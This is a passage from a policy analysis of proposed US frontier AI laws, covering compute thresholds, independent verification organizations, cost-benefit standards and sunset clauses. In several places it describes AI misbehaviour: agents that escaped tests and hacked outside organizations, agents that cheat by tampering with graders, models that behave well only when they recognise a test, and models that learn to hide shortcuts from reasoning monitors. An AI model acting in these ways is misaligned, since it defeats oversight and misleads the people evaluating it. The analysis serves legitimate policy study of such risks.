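King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation who supports the bill, calls this a loophole. He would put a company in the top tier if it passed either the revenue or the spending test. That would cover Company C, but also any company with more than $5 billion in revenue that trained a single frontier model on a modest budget. A test based only on spending, like the one in the Carnegie proposal, would be cleaner. Company C would qualify because it spent $12 billion over three years, and so at least $4 billion in one of them. Company A might not, since it could have spent less than $1 billion every year.

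California's SB 53 would be more lenient toward A than the federal bill would be. It reserves its heavier duties for frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so those duties would not apply to A or C. A company's revenue is a reasonable guide to whether it can afford to comply, but a poor guide to what its models can do.

### How a fixed compute line drifts

Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computation. The Reason Foundation reports that this algorithmic efficiency has often doubled every 16 months. At that rate, the compute needed after *t* months to match what 10^26 operations achieved at the start is:

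10^26 × 2^(−*t*/16)

If efficiency doubles every 16 months, the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of about 4.8 in three years. A developer could then match a model that once took 10^26 operations with roughly 2.1 × 10^25, well below the 10^26 threshold. After about four and a half years, the requirement would fall below even the EU's threshold of 10^25. If efficiency doubled every eight months instead, the three-year figure would be about 4.4 × 10^24.

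Companies are also using more compute. xAI's Grok 3 was the first model to pass 10^26 operations, in February 2025. Maldonado cites the research group Epoch AI, which projects that about 30 notable models will exceed that threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. A fixed threshold can therefore miss small, efficient models while covering a growing number that are no longer at the frontier.

American export controls had a similar problem in the 1990s. They defined a supercomputer by its theoretical operations per second, and ordinary computers soon reached the threshold. Bullock and colleagues recount that the Clinton administration had to revise the threshold repeatedly. Eventually the measure itself became obsolete, and for several years the controls were ineffective at best.

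The FRONTIER Act provides for a review of its thresholds at least every two years, but it allows the responsible official only to "increase" them. The official must also consider algorithmic efficiency, although greater efficiency is usually a reason to lower a compute threshold. King wants officials to be able to raise or lower the compute threshold, and would let a high score on an approved benchmark bring a model under the rules regardless of compute. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*, a critique from August 2026, also objects to the one-way power and adds that the bill gives the new office no authorized funding or special hiring authority. The earlier Great American AI Act draft authorized $100 million a year for CAISI.

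The restriction partly addresses the fear that thresholds will gradually be lowered to cover smaller firms, since only Congress could lower them. But the export-control precedent is only partly relevant. Raising the threshold was the obvious remedy there, while AI thresholds may also need to be lowered. If cheap models become dangerous, officials will have to wait for a new statute.

Other laws handle updates differently. The European Commission can amend its threshold itself. In California, the legislature has to act, but the California Department of Technology must recommend changes by January 1, 2027, and every year after that. The *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* lists what the department must consider, including whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them and whether outsiders can verify that it does. Those criteria favor thresholds based on compute and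 spending over ones based on capability tests.

### Open-weight models

When a company publishes a model's weights, other people gain control over how the model is used. Under the FRONTIER Act, releasing weights can count as a substantial modification, which requires the original developer to publish a new transparency report. This rightly places the duty on the developer at the last point when it can still decide against the release.

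Someone who downloads the model and removes its safeguards is much harder to target. California's definition of a frontier developer covers only a person who has used, or intends to use, enough compute to meet its threshold, so a small team doing cheap fine-tuning would not qualify. A spending test would not cover that team either. SB 1047 would have covered anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost of more than $10 million, but it would still have left out inexpensive changes.

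A capability trigger could cover the modified model, but authorities would have to find every copy. Use-based law could punish someone who caused harm with it, if that person could be caught. Ball and Ramakrishnan worry that restrictions on possessing powerful models would endanger personal liberty and might fail without international cooperation. They have more confidence in making critical infrastructure harder to attack. Targeting developers can delay the spread of a dangerous open model, but it offers little control once the model has spread.

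### Internal models and the EU research exemption

A company can also use a model internally without releasing it. The FRONTIER Act would require large developers to cover internal use in their safety frameworks and report catastrophic risks arising from it. California also requires summaries of assessments of these risks. Developing a model is one of the triggers for Illinois's rules, although the main disclosure duties begin with deployment, according to Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary.

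The EU's AI Act ties its duties more closely to the market. Its definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before release. This exemption is understandable, since laboratories train many experimental models that they never release, but it may also cover some of the most capable models in existence.

That question became practical after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that agents had escaped from tests and hacked outside organizations. The EU's AI Office found the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use models. Constantin's *'AI must remain under human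 direction'* (2026) reports that, according to lawyers, the Act does not cover testing because of its research exemption.

Andrš (2026), however, contends in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the EU AI Act may cover models that a company never releases publicly. The Act's separate exemption for developing AI systems also excludes "testing in real-world conditions," according to *EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny*. That phrase fits an escaped agent poorly, even though the agent reaches the real world, because the Act uses it for planned trials with human participants and prior approval.

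The Commission may instead treat the incidents as failures of risk assessment during internal research, people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg. Stanciuc (2026) relays their account in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*: formal proceedings could begin in December or slip to January, with possible fines of up to 3% of annual sales. On December 6 the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies. A law that covered developers by their spending would have applied to both companies whether or not the escaped models were on the market, though it would still have needed a specific duty to contain models.

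## Outcome-focused: setting results instead of methods

A duty to contain models can take several forms. Lawmakers could tell companies which security measures to install, or they could forbid escapes and leave the security to the companies. They could require each company to write a containment plan and follow it. Or they could do nothing in advance and let the victims of an escape sue. Scholars of regulation have a name for each approach:

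| Kind of rule | Example | When a company falls foul of it |
|---|---|---|
| Prescriptive | Test models only on machines with no internet connection | It connects a machine |
| Performance-based | No model may reach an outside system during a test | A model gets out |
| Management-based | Write a containment plan, follow it and keep it current | It has no plan, or ignores the plan |
| Liability after harm | Compensate anyone an escaped model injures | A victim proves the company responsible |

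Only the performance-based rule is strictly outcome-focused. If a company fully follows a sensible plan and a model escapes anyway, the company has broken the performance-based rule but not the management-based one. A company that has no plan but is lucky enough to avoid an escape has broken only the management-based rule.

### Why most frontier laws regulate management

Prescriptive rules require the most knowledge from regulators. *Leashes, not guardrails* (Coglianese and Crum, 2025) gives the example of a ban on using race as an input to AI models. A model may still learn to discriminate by using zip codes, which correlate with race, and the ban could stop developers from checking whether it does.

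Coglianese and Crum also doubt that fixed performance tests suit general-purpose models. Regulators can test an AI-assisted braking system like any other braking system because it has one job, but a general-purpose model has too many uses for that. They therefore favor management-based regulation, which they compare to a leash because it lets the company explore while requiring people to oversee the model at every stage of its development and use. Their argument supports flexible regulation, but not outcome-focused regulation in the strict sense.

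*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) examines the separate choice of how specific a rule should be. "AI systems should be safe and secure" is a principle that names an outcome too vaguely for anyone to test for it. A requirement to fine-tune models using human feedback is a specific rule about method. Specific rules give developers more certainty and cost less to enforce, but they go out of date quickly and encourage box-ticking.

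Schuett and colleagues would mostly start with principles, have regulators and third parties watch closely how companies apply them, and move toward specific rules over time. They say this advice assumes that safety practices are still immature, that developers are best placed to improve them but have incentives that differ from the public interest, and that regulators can judge a company's practices better than they can write detailed rules. The last assumption is open to doubt, because an official who lacks the expertise to write a good test may struggle to recognize one. Schuett and colleagues accept that regulators have limited expertise, so they want governments to build it up urgently.

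Most frontier AI laws are management-based. California, New York and Illinois require large developers to follow safety frameworks that the developers write themselves. Letting companies choose their own safety measures is not the same as requiring a result, though people call these laws outcome-focused because they allow that choice. Hadfield and Clark conclude in *Regulatory Markets* (2023, later updated) that almost all Western AI regulation is management-based. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires developers to assess and reduce risks without setting how much risk is acceptable.

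Legislators often hope that industry standards will supply the missing detail. Hadfield and Clark looked at ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. It requires a business to adopt objectives such as fairness, assess its impacts and keep records, but the business decides what those objectives mean in practice, so it could comply fully while following a poor plan.

China has come closer to a true performance standard. Developers there must keep one bank of at least 500 questions that a model should refuse and another of at least 500 that it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95% of the forbidden questions and no more than 5% of the permitted ones. An inspector can check those numbers without judging the developer's plan. Hadfield and Clark note, however, that nobody yet knows how the standard affects the quality and cost of the models.

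A 95% refusal rate may be good enough for ordinary offensive content, but it is far too low for help with a biological weapon. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, someone who tried 20 times would have a 64% chance of getting at least one answer.

### Why rare disasters are hard to regulate by results

Performance-based rules work best when the bad outcome is common enough to measure, as car crashes are. Frontier AI laws mostly address disasters that have not happened. If a company can break a rule only by causing mass casualties, the rule works much like liability after harm. A legislator could instead limit the probability of a disaster, but then somebody would have to show that a model is below the limit.

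Suppose that a model has the same unknown probability *p* of failing each test, and that the tests are independent. The chance of passing *n* tests in a row is then (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the 95% upper bound on the failure rate, a statistician asks how large *p* could be before a clean record became a one-in-twenty event:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so:

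*p* ≈ 3/*n*

If a model completes 300 tests without a failure, its failure rate is at most about 1%, with 95% confidence. One failure among the 300 would raise that bound to about 1.6%. Showing that the rate is at most one in a million takes about three million tests without a failure, and even that rate might be too high. A model that failed that often and handled 100 million such tasks a day would fail about 100 times daily.

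Computers can run millions of short tests, so the number required is not always the biggest obstacle. The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use and that each result is independent evidence. Both assumptions fail if a model can recognize tests and behaves well only during them. The clean results would then share a single cause, so they would not be independent evidence of safety. Three million of them would tightly bound the model's failure rate in tests but not its failure rate elsewhere.

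For example, an evaluator might think there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerous but always behaves during tests, and a 90% chance that it is safe. The model would pass every test in either case, so the evaluator should still put the chance that it is dangerous at 10%, however many tests it passes.

Human attackers create a similar problem because they look for whatever the testers missed. A failure that is rare in ordinary use may therefore be easy to cause on purpose.

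Evaluators can disguise their tests or study a model's internal workings. They can also estimate the probability of each step toward a disaster, much as nuclear engineers do to check reactors against numerical safety goals. All of these methods require expert judgment as well as measurement. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) observed that AI evaluation lacked a rigorous science. It advised California to "trust but verify" by having companies disclose more and outsiders check what they disclose.

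### From regulatory markets to the FRONTIER Act

Independent verification lets the government set the outcome while specialists judge whether a company has achieved it. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, first circulated their version of this approach in 2019. They argue that ordinary regulation falls short because governments lack the technical skill to turn a goal into workable requirements, and the industry bodies that have the skill are not accountable to voters and shouldn't decide how much risk the public must bear.

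In what Hadfield and Clark call a regulatory market, the government sets the required outcome and licenses private regulators that can show their methods achieve it. AI companies must hire a licensed regulator, but they can choose which one and switch later. Hadfield and Clark expect competition to attract investment in better oversight. The threat of losing a license is supposed to stop the regulators from competing by being lenient.

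Under one outcome-focused proposal for biological weapons, the government would set a date by which every frontier developer needed a contract with a licensed testing company. An expert group would license companies whose work justified "high confidence" that skilled attackers couldn't use a model to help non-state groups produce certain toxins. The experts would decide what counted as high confidence and revise their requirements as they learned more.

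The FRONTIER Act adapts the idea for very large developers. The bill's text, listed on LegiScan, sets out the following process:

1. An organization that wants to be an IVO submits a plan covering its test methods, its staff's qualifications, and how it will keep its methods up to date. The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, a new official, can license it only after finding that it is independent of the AI industry and that every element of the plan is adequate.
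2. Each very large developer hires a licensed IVO. Existing developers have up to a year after the government first licenses an IVO with room for a client. If nobody qualifies for a license, the duty never begins.
3. The developer gives the IVO access to the unredacted records, staff and systems that it reasonably needs. The developer can impose security restrictions, but the IVO must report any material limits on its access.
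4. At least every six months, the IVO sends a report to the government and the developer at the same time. The developer has 14 days to explain how it will respond, and the IVO then has seven days to judge whether the response is adequate. A redacted version of the report becomes public.
5. If the IVO concludes that an earlier favorable finding no longer holds, it has seven days to file a supplementary report.
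6. If the IVO determines that a model's safeguards fall short in a way that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary can then consider an emergency order.

The 72 hours start when the IVO makes its determination, so a referral could still come weeks after the first sign of trouble if the IVO investigated slowly. The developer could also release a model before the next report was due. Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, pointed out that the earlier Great American AI Act draft gave no federal agency a veto over a model's release. The FRONTIER Act doesn't require prior approval either.

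IVOs would have less power than the private regulators Hadfield and Clark proposed, which could impose requirements on their clients and collect fines. An IVO could only recommend changes. A developer would face penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day if it didn't hire an IVO, give it access or respond to its reports, but the bill sets no fine for failing to reduce catastrophic risk to an acceptable level.

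Fathom, an organization that supports independent verification, praised the bill for holding both companies and verifiers to "one public standard." In practice the standard would be stricter for verifiers, which could lose their licenses if models they had verified fell short, unless they had identified the problem and the developer had ignored adequate recommendations. The bill therefore combines management-based duties for developers with a partly outcome-based license for verifiers.

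This is still more demanding than the annual audit the bill would require of all large developers. King compares the audit to checking that a student has answered the essay question, and the IVO's work to judging whether the argument is sound. There is little experience to show how well the IVO's review would work. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), Virginia has passed a law on IVOs, but it only requires state officials to study whether using them is feasible.

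### A very profitable and very dangerous model

Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer has done enough if a model's "anticipated benefits" outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and magnitude of both. Suppose a model would produce $500 billion in benefits each year but have a 1% chance each year of helping someone start a pandemic that killed a million people. If each life is worth $10 million, the deaths would cost $10 trillion, and a 1% chance of that is an expected cost of $100 billion a year. The model would pass because its expected benefits are larger.

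The same model would pass at any annual probability below 5%, but a model with the same 1% risk and only $50 billion in benefits would fail. On this reading, a developer can expose the public to more danger if its product is more valuable. The people who would die in the pandemic might never have used the model, and the bill leaves unclear whether the developer's profits count as benefits.

The standard could also excuse a developer from taking cheap precautions. Suppose that spending $1 billion a year would cut the annual risk of a pandemic from 1% to 0.1%. The expected cost of a pandemic would fall by $90 billion, which makes the precaution an excellent investment for society. But the standard would not require it, because the profitable model already passes.

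Regulators routinely compare costs and benefits, and a standard of zero risk would probably ban every highly capable model. The FRONTIER Act's test would at least exclude a dangerous model that did little good. Lawmakers could improve the test by adding a maximum level of risk and requiring developers to take any precaution whose benefits clearly exceeded its cost.

Even an improved standard would depend on probabilities that nobody can measure well. If another IVO put the annual risk of a pandemic at 10%, the expected cost would be $1 trillion and the profitable model would fail. No feasible number of tests would show which IVO was right.

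The bill would also leave IVOs to weigh economic gains against lives, the kind of political decision Hadfield and Clark wanted to keep out of private hands. The Under Secretary could limit the IVOs' discretion through the minimum requirements for assessments, and would have to approve each IVO's methods before granting a license.

### Auditor independence

Each developer would choose its own IVO. King expects companies to avoid IVOs that are slow, incompetent or expensive, and thinks the threat of losing their licenses will keep IVOs rigorous. But a developer also has a reason to avoid the strictest IVO, and the threat works only if the government can detect leniency. Since catastrophes are rare, a careless IVO could have a clean record for years.

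Hadfield and Clark recognize the danger and cite two precedents. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit rating agencies had protection from liability for their mistakes and no formal government oversight. Before two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, the Federal Aviation Administration had relied heavily on Boeing to certify its own systems, and had too little money to supervise the process properly.

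The FRONTIER Act would subject IVOs to more oversight than the rating agencies had. The Under Secretary could order a new assessment to check an IVO's findings, and Congress's audit office would report each year on whether IVOs were independent. But the bill also protects IVOs from almost all lawsuits over catastrophes involving models they have assessed. Victims could sue only for death or serious injury caused by willful misconduct, which they would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. Some protection is reasonable, since a small organization could hardly insure itself against a pandemic, but this better supports a cap on damages than near-total immunity.

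The market may also be too small for real competition. *Both eyes open* (2023), a mathematical model of private regulators' incentives, allows for far fewer regulators than AI companies, though the ratio depends on which companies the law covers. Hadfield and Clark warn that two or three clients wouldn't support a competitive market. The FRONTIER Act's top tier would probably contain only a handful of developers, so an IVO that offended one of them could lose a large share of its income.

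The bill bars developers from tying a compliance auditor's pay to the result. It leaves the detailed conflict-of-interest rules for IVOs to later regulations. The government could instead assign IVOs to developers and pay them from a levy on the industry. That would reduce the incentive to please clients, but it would also remove much of the competition that Hadfield and Clark rely on.

### Turning measurements into rules

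Catastrophes are rare, but lesser misbehavior may be common enough to measure. An evaluator could give an AI agent a set of tasks and record how often it cheats, for instance by tampering with the program that grades its work.

A lawmaker could turn that rate into a performance-based rule by prohibiting the release of agents that cheat in more than, say, 5% of runs. But repeated runs of the same few tasks provide less evidence than the same number of independent tests. Cheating on a task is also very different from causing mass casualties, so although a high rate would be a useful warning, a low one wouldn't establish that catastrophic risk is low.

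Developers would also have a reason to train their models to do well on any test with legal consequences. Suppose inspectors counted the shortcuts a model mentioned in its written reasoning, and the developer penalized the model during training for mentioning them. The model might learn to take fewer shortcuts, or just to stop mentioning them.

An inspector who relied on a model's written reasoning could conclude that the model was behaving better when it had only become better at hiding its shortcuts. A regulator that set a target for reducing visible shortcuts would risk making models harder to monitor.

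An IVO with access to unredacted records could look for problems that a published score would not show. It would also need to ask why a model seemed safe.

If the main reason was that the model wasn't capable enough to do much harm, a more capable successor could be dangerous even if the company followed the same safety framework.

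## Time-bound: sunset clauses, expiring orders and their record

A safety framework written for one generation of models may be wrong for the next, and so may a law. One way to deal with this is to put a date in the law. Lawmakers have five main devices:

- A *sunset clause* ends all or part of a law on a stated date unless lawmakers renew it.
- A *review clause* requires someone to examine the law by a stated date, but the law stays in force whatever the review finds.
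- An *expiring emergency order* restricts a particular company or activity for a limited period. The order lapses, but the official keeps the power to issue others.
- A *moratorium* suspends an activity. The activity may be research or trade, but it may also be regulation itself.
- A *postponed start date* delays the moment when a new rule begins to bind anyone.

People use terms like "sunset clause" loosely. In *Sunrises Without Sunsets*, McKinley defined a sunset law as one that requires periodic review of the reasons for keeping a law or agency, which is closer to a review clause. The simplest way to tell the two apart is by what happens if nobody acts.

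| Device | If nobody acts | Who gains from inaction |
|---|---|---|
| Sunset clause | The law ends | The law's opponents |
| Review clause | The law continues | The law's supporters |
| Expiring emergency order | The restriction ends | The restricted company |
| Moratorium with an end date | The activity can resume | People who want the activity |
| Moratorium without an end date | The ban continues | People who want the ban |
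| Postponed start date | The rule takes effect | The rule's supporters |

These defaults matter because passing a federal law is hard. It usually takes majorities in both chambers and the president's signature. Opponents of a permanent law need all of that to repeal it. A sunset clause shifts the burden to the law's supporters, who need the same approval to extend it, so either chamber can end the law by never holding a vote.

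A postponed start date is riskier for a rule's supporters than the table suggests, because the delay gives opponents time to change the rule. Colorado's legislators, for example, postponed the start of their AI law from February to June 30, 2026, then replaced the law in May, before it took effect.

### A law that would last three years

The Great American AI Act draft would preempt state law for three years. DLA Piper notes that the draft's duties to publish safety information and hire outside auditors would end after the same period. The provisions that write CAISI, the federal AI standards center, into law would also expire then, according to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. Other parts of the draft would last longer. The *Section-by-Section Summary, Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office lists an extension to 2035 for a 2015 law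 that lets companies share information about cyber threats.

The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions, Great American AI Act* (2026) explains that the preemption's expiry date would make Congress "remain engaged" as technology and case law changed. A time limit can also make a proposal easier to accept. In 2025, supporters of the ban on state AI laws cut it from ten years to five in search of a compromise, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* recounts, though the Senate still removed it.

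Three years isn't long to find out whether an audit regime works. At one audit every six months, each developer could undergo at most six. The first would be due within a year of enactment, and the government would have to license auditors before then. If the draft became law on February 1, 2027, and licensing took the full year, each developer would have four audits due, in February and August of 2028 and 2029, and a fifth due on the day the law expired. Congress would probably have to start work on a renewal during 2029, with two or three audit reports on each company.

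If Congress let the whole package lapse, the preemption would end on the same day as the federal duties. Development would still be restricted if California, New York and Illinois had kept their own frontier laws on the books, because they could enforce them again. If only the federal duties expired, the preemption would still block those state laws, and developers would have no such duties at either level. They would have both sets if only the preemption expired.

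*The Pivotal Politics of Temporary Legislation*, which models the renewal process, concludes that renewal depends on whether certain key legislators find the permanent policy that would apply after a lapse acceptable, not on the temporary policy itself. For the draft, that permanent policy is state regulation. AI companies that dislike the federal duties might lobby to renew them because they would dislike a patchwork of state laws more. A senator who preferred the state laws would have a reason to block renewal, even if the audits had worked well.

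The libertarian Cato Institute's greatest concern about the draft is that it would set up a complex system of governance and then wind most of it down in three years. Cato was comparing the draft with the export-control directive of June 2026. Anthropic cut off every customer from Mythos and Fable, not only foreign nationals, to be sure of complying with the directive. Companies may well prefer a modest rule that lasts to a drastic one that an official improvises.

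### What expires under the FRONTIER Act

The sponsors dropped the three-year limit when they turned the draft's frontier provisions into a bill. The FRONTIER Act's text on LegiScan contains no sunset clause for the Act as a whole, for developers' duties or for the preemption of state laws. States would have to persuade Congress to return the powers they would have recovered after three years under the draft.

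The bill relies mostly on review clauses. The new Under Secretary would have to review the minimum requirements for safety frameworks every year and the coverage thresholds every two years. From January 2028, Congress would receive an annual report on safety incidents. The duties and the preemption would both continue even if everyone ignored these reviews, so the leading federal bill, though targeted, is mostly not time-bound.

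The exception is its emergency power. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend work on a model, or its release or internal use, if it presented an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary, FRONTIER Act* specifies that the Secretary could renew it only on a "fresh finding." Suppose that the Secretary served a provisional order on March 1, 2027:

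1. The developer would have until March 11 to apply for an expedited hearing.
2. If it applied on March 11, the Secretary would have to decide by April 10.
3. The provisional order would lapse on April 15. If the Secretary decided the hearing early, the order would lapse seven days after that decision.
4. A final order issued on April 15 would lapse on July 14.
5. One full renewal would extend the restriction to October 12.

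The Secretary could issue a final order only while the provisional one was in effect, so a careful official would sign by April 14 to avoid a dispute about timing.

If the Secretary hadn't decided the hearing by April 15, the provisional order would lapse and the Secretary could no longer issue a final one. Nor could the Secretary issue another provisional order against the same activity unless the facts had materially changed. The company could then resume work on a model that the government still considered an imminent danger. Before that date, the government would have the advantage, because no court could review a provisional order until a final one followed, except to hear a constitutional challenge.

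The 90-day limit is easier to extend because the bill doesn't cap renewals. A restriction could last for years, but only if an official kept certifying that the danger was still imminent. Each renewal would require a new written finding based on the facts at the time, and the Secretary would have to notify Congress within three days. The developer could challenge the order in federal court in Washington.

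The bill would also make these orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. The deadlines would therefore apply if an official repeated the June directive for that reason, but they might not apply if the official gave a different reason, such as ordinary export policy.

### Rules that start late

Europe's AI Act delays the start of many of its rules. Duties for developers of general-purpose models began on August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

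In November 2025, the Commission also proposed delaying the Act's duties for high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, which were due to begin in August 2026. European standards bodies were running late, so companies did not yet have the technical standards they needed. The duties would instead begin a set period after the Commission confirmed that the standards were ready, but no later than December 2, 2027, for uses such as hiring, and August 2, 2028, for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

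Without those final dates, slow standards bodies could have suspended the law indefinitely. The FRONTIER Act sets no such date for its requirement to hire an IVO, which would begin only after the government had licensed one.

Frazier, in *Good Policymaking in the Age of AI*, recommends "sunrise clauses," which require a regulator to show that it can enforce a law before the law takes effect. He cites California's privacy agency, which missed its deadlines for writing rules, so a court postponed enforcement. A sunrise clause would protect companies from an unprepared regulator, but it would also let legislators who opposed a law block it by refusing to fund the agency. The clause therefore needs a final date too.

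### How temporary measures have ended

Temporary laws are not a novelty. Gersen (2007), in *Temporary Legislation*, traces their long history in the United States and elsewhere, and observes that they make up a significant part of Congress's work. The measures most often compared with AI rules ended in different ways:

| Measure | Began | First end date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause on some recombinant DNA experiments | July 1974 | None | Most work cleared to resume in February 1975; federal guidelines in 1976 |
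| Ban on internet access taxes | October 1998 | October 2001 | Permanent since February 2016 |
| PATRIOT Act surveillance powers | October 2001 | December 2005 | Most made permanent in 2006; the rest lapsed in March 2020 |
| Bar on safety rules for private spaceflight | December 2004 | December 2012 | Extended repeatedly, now to January 2028 |
| Funding pause on gain-of-function research | October 2014 | None | Lifted in December 2017 |

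The spaceflight bar is the closest precedent for a freeze on AI regulation. Congress wanted companies to experiment while passengers accepted the risk in writing, so it stopped the Federal Aviation Administration from setting rules to protect the people on board, except in response to serious accidents and near misses. In October 2014, a test flight of Virgin Galactic's SpaceShipTwo crashed and killed the co-pilot. The following year, Congress extended the bar to 2023. If the current expiry date holds, a learning period meant to last eight years will have lasted 23. The agency will then regain the power to write safety rules, but none will take effect automatically.

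The ban on internet access taxes lapsed in November 2003, and Congress restored it retroactively 13 months later. Opposing an extension was politically awkward because a lapse could look like a tax increase. Congress passed its 1957 nuclear liability law as a ten-year measure, and it is still in force.

The PATRIOT Act's record is more mixed. Congress passed it about six weeks after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and set 16 surveillance provisions to expire at the end of 2005. In March 2006, Congress made 14 of them permanent. The other two covered demands for business records and wiretaps that follow a suspect from phone to phone. Congress extended both several times, along with a 2004 power to monitor foreign suspects who had no known link to a terrorist group.

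In 2013, Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, revealed that the government had used the business-records power to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. When the three powers expired in June 2015, Congress let them lapse for less than two days, then renewed them in a law that ended the bulk collection. They lapsed again in March 2020, when the House and Senate failed to agree on another renewal. Renewals before 2013 had not exposed the bulk collection to the public, but the expiry date gave critics a way to demand reform without first finding enough votes to repeal the law.

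Neither research pause had a fixed end date. In 1974, the biochemist Paul Berg and colleagues asked other scientists to put off certain gene-splicing experiments, including some that could give bacteria new antibiotic resistance. Seven months later, scientists meeting at Asilomar in California agreed that most of the work could go ahead with suitable containment.

The gain-of-function pause lasted much longer, at 38 months. It stopped new federal funding for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or easier to transmit. The government lifted it once health officials had adopted a process for reviewing such projects before funding them. Both pauses gave people time to agree on a lasting rule, but neither would have ended automatically if they had failed to agree. Both were also much narrower in scope than most proposals to pause AI.

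Other measures have ended on schedule. The Resolution Trust Corporation closed at the end of 1995, having largely finished selling the assets of failed savings institutions. The federal ban on assault weapons still had many supporters, but they couldn't get a renewal through Congress, and it expired in September 2004 after ten years. Temporary rules therefore don't always become permanent. They tend to last when a well-organized group benefits and few legislators want to be responsible for a lapse.

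These famous cases may not be typical. In *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws*, Jones and Quandt analyzed American states, where some laws set end dates for whole agencies and others for individual regulations. Agency sunsets were associated with the most consistent gains, though their size and durability varied by state. Sunsets for regulations helped only if legislators had to conduct a serious review and the regulations would actually lapse unless renewed. Otherwise the dates became symbolic. The study supports well-enforced sunset clauses, but it measures their economic effects and doesn't establish how often they end laws.

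Expiry dates seem to be rare outside emergencies. *Beyond Falsehoods 2026* (Abbas, Chesterman and Putra, 2026) examined 409 laws, proposals and policies on online misinformation worldwide, and found that sunset clauses and mandatory legislative reviews were uncommon except in responses to COVID-19. Many of those emergency measures had fixed end dates, and they account for a substantial share of the 34 instruments classed as repealed or withdrawn. The risks of frontier AI may have no end as obvious as a pandemic's, which would make it harder for legislators to let the rules expire.

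Review clauses have an uneven record too. Frazier reports that nine federal agencies analyzed more than 1,300 regulations between 2001 and 2006, which led to very few changes. A later study of hundreds of reviews by 22 agencies found that the agencies revised, clarified or eliminated text 90% of the time. Frazier takes this as a sign that rules often need reform, but the figure counts a clarified sentence the same as an abolished requirement, so it is weak evidence of how many rules were seriously wrong.

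### Objections to expiry dates

Companies may hesitate to invest in complying with a law that could soon expire, and Frazier accepts that a vague sunset clause can leave them uncertain. The problem is probably worse for auditors than for AI developers, whose largest investments are in chips and data centers that will be useful with or without the law. An auditor such as an IVO might exist only because the law requires developers to hire one.

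Suppose setting up an IVO costs $20 million and paid work begins a year after enactment. If that work could end two years later, the organization would need to recover $10 million a year on top of its running costs. Under a ten-year law, it would have nine years of work and need to recover only about $2.2 million a year. A short sunset could therefore leave developers with fewer auditors to choose from and higher fees.

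Some of the investment may still be useful after a law expires. *After the sunset* argues that temporary legislation can affect behavior beyond its end date, including behavior that doesn't depend on enforcement. A developer that had built a good system for tracking incidents might keep it because it was useful, but would be less likely to keep publishing embarrassing audit reports.

Each renewal also gives lobbyists a scheduled chance to weaken the law. A few wealthy AI companies could afford a campaign every three years more easily than most consumer groups could. But companies can lobby against permanent laws too, and with an expiry date, smaller groups know when to concentrate their efforts.

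*Lasting legislation* (Kysar, 2011) goes further, arguing that sunset provisions harm the political process and lack the benefits their supporters claim. Part of the argument concerns the federal budget, including the theory that temporary laws make Congress face the full cost of a policy. That part matters much less for frontier AI rules, because companies would bear most of the cost.

Kysar also doubts that sunset provisions tend to give lawmakers better information or more flexibility. This is a stronger objection to an AI law, since learning is one of the main reasons to make the law temporary. But audits and incident reports produce information that an expiry date alone does not, so a temporary transparency law could leave Congress better informed than a temporary tax break would.

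A law may also lapse when people need it. The 2015 law that gave companies legal protection for sharing cyber-threat information expired on October 1, 2025, as the federal government shut down, and Congress didn't restore it until mid-November. Companies lost that protection because of disputes that had little to do with whether it worked. In June 2026, Roll Call reported that a long-term renewal was still stuck, partly because of political objections to the Homeland Security Department's cybersecurity agency.

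The risk of a gap grows with the number of renewals. If each renewal independently had a 90% chance of passing on time, a law would have a 66% chance of getting through four renewals without a lapse. Regular renewal can work, as it has for the fees drug companies pay the Food and Drug Administration, which Congress has reauthorized every five years since 1992. But 90% may be optimistic for AI, given how many bills Saxena found had stalled before a House vote.

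Congress can also renew a law without examining it, often by putting the extension into a large bill that it wants to pass for other reasons. It made the ban on internet access taxes permanent in a trade enforcement law, and most recently extended the spaceflight bar in a bill reauthorizing the Federal Aviation Administration. A vote for either bill was hardly a judgment on whether the temporary measure had worked. Frazier warns that legislators may win over opponents by promising a faithful review later, only for political conditions to change before it takes place.

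Measures that prevent lapses tend to make careless renewals more likely, and vice versa. An automatic extension would avoid a gap but make the expiry date less credible. Requiring a two-thirds vote would make it harder to renew a law without scrutiny, but it would let a minority end a useful one.

### What a well-made clause contains

Frazier considers these problems solvable through better drafting. His suggestions, the historical cases and Jones and Quandt's findings support several features for a sunset clause in a frontier AI law:

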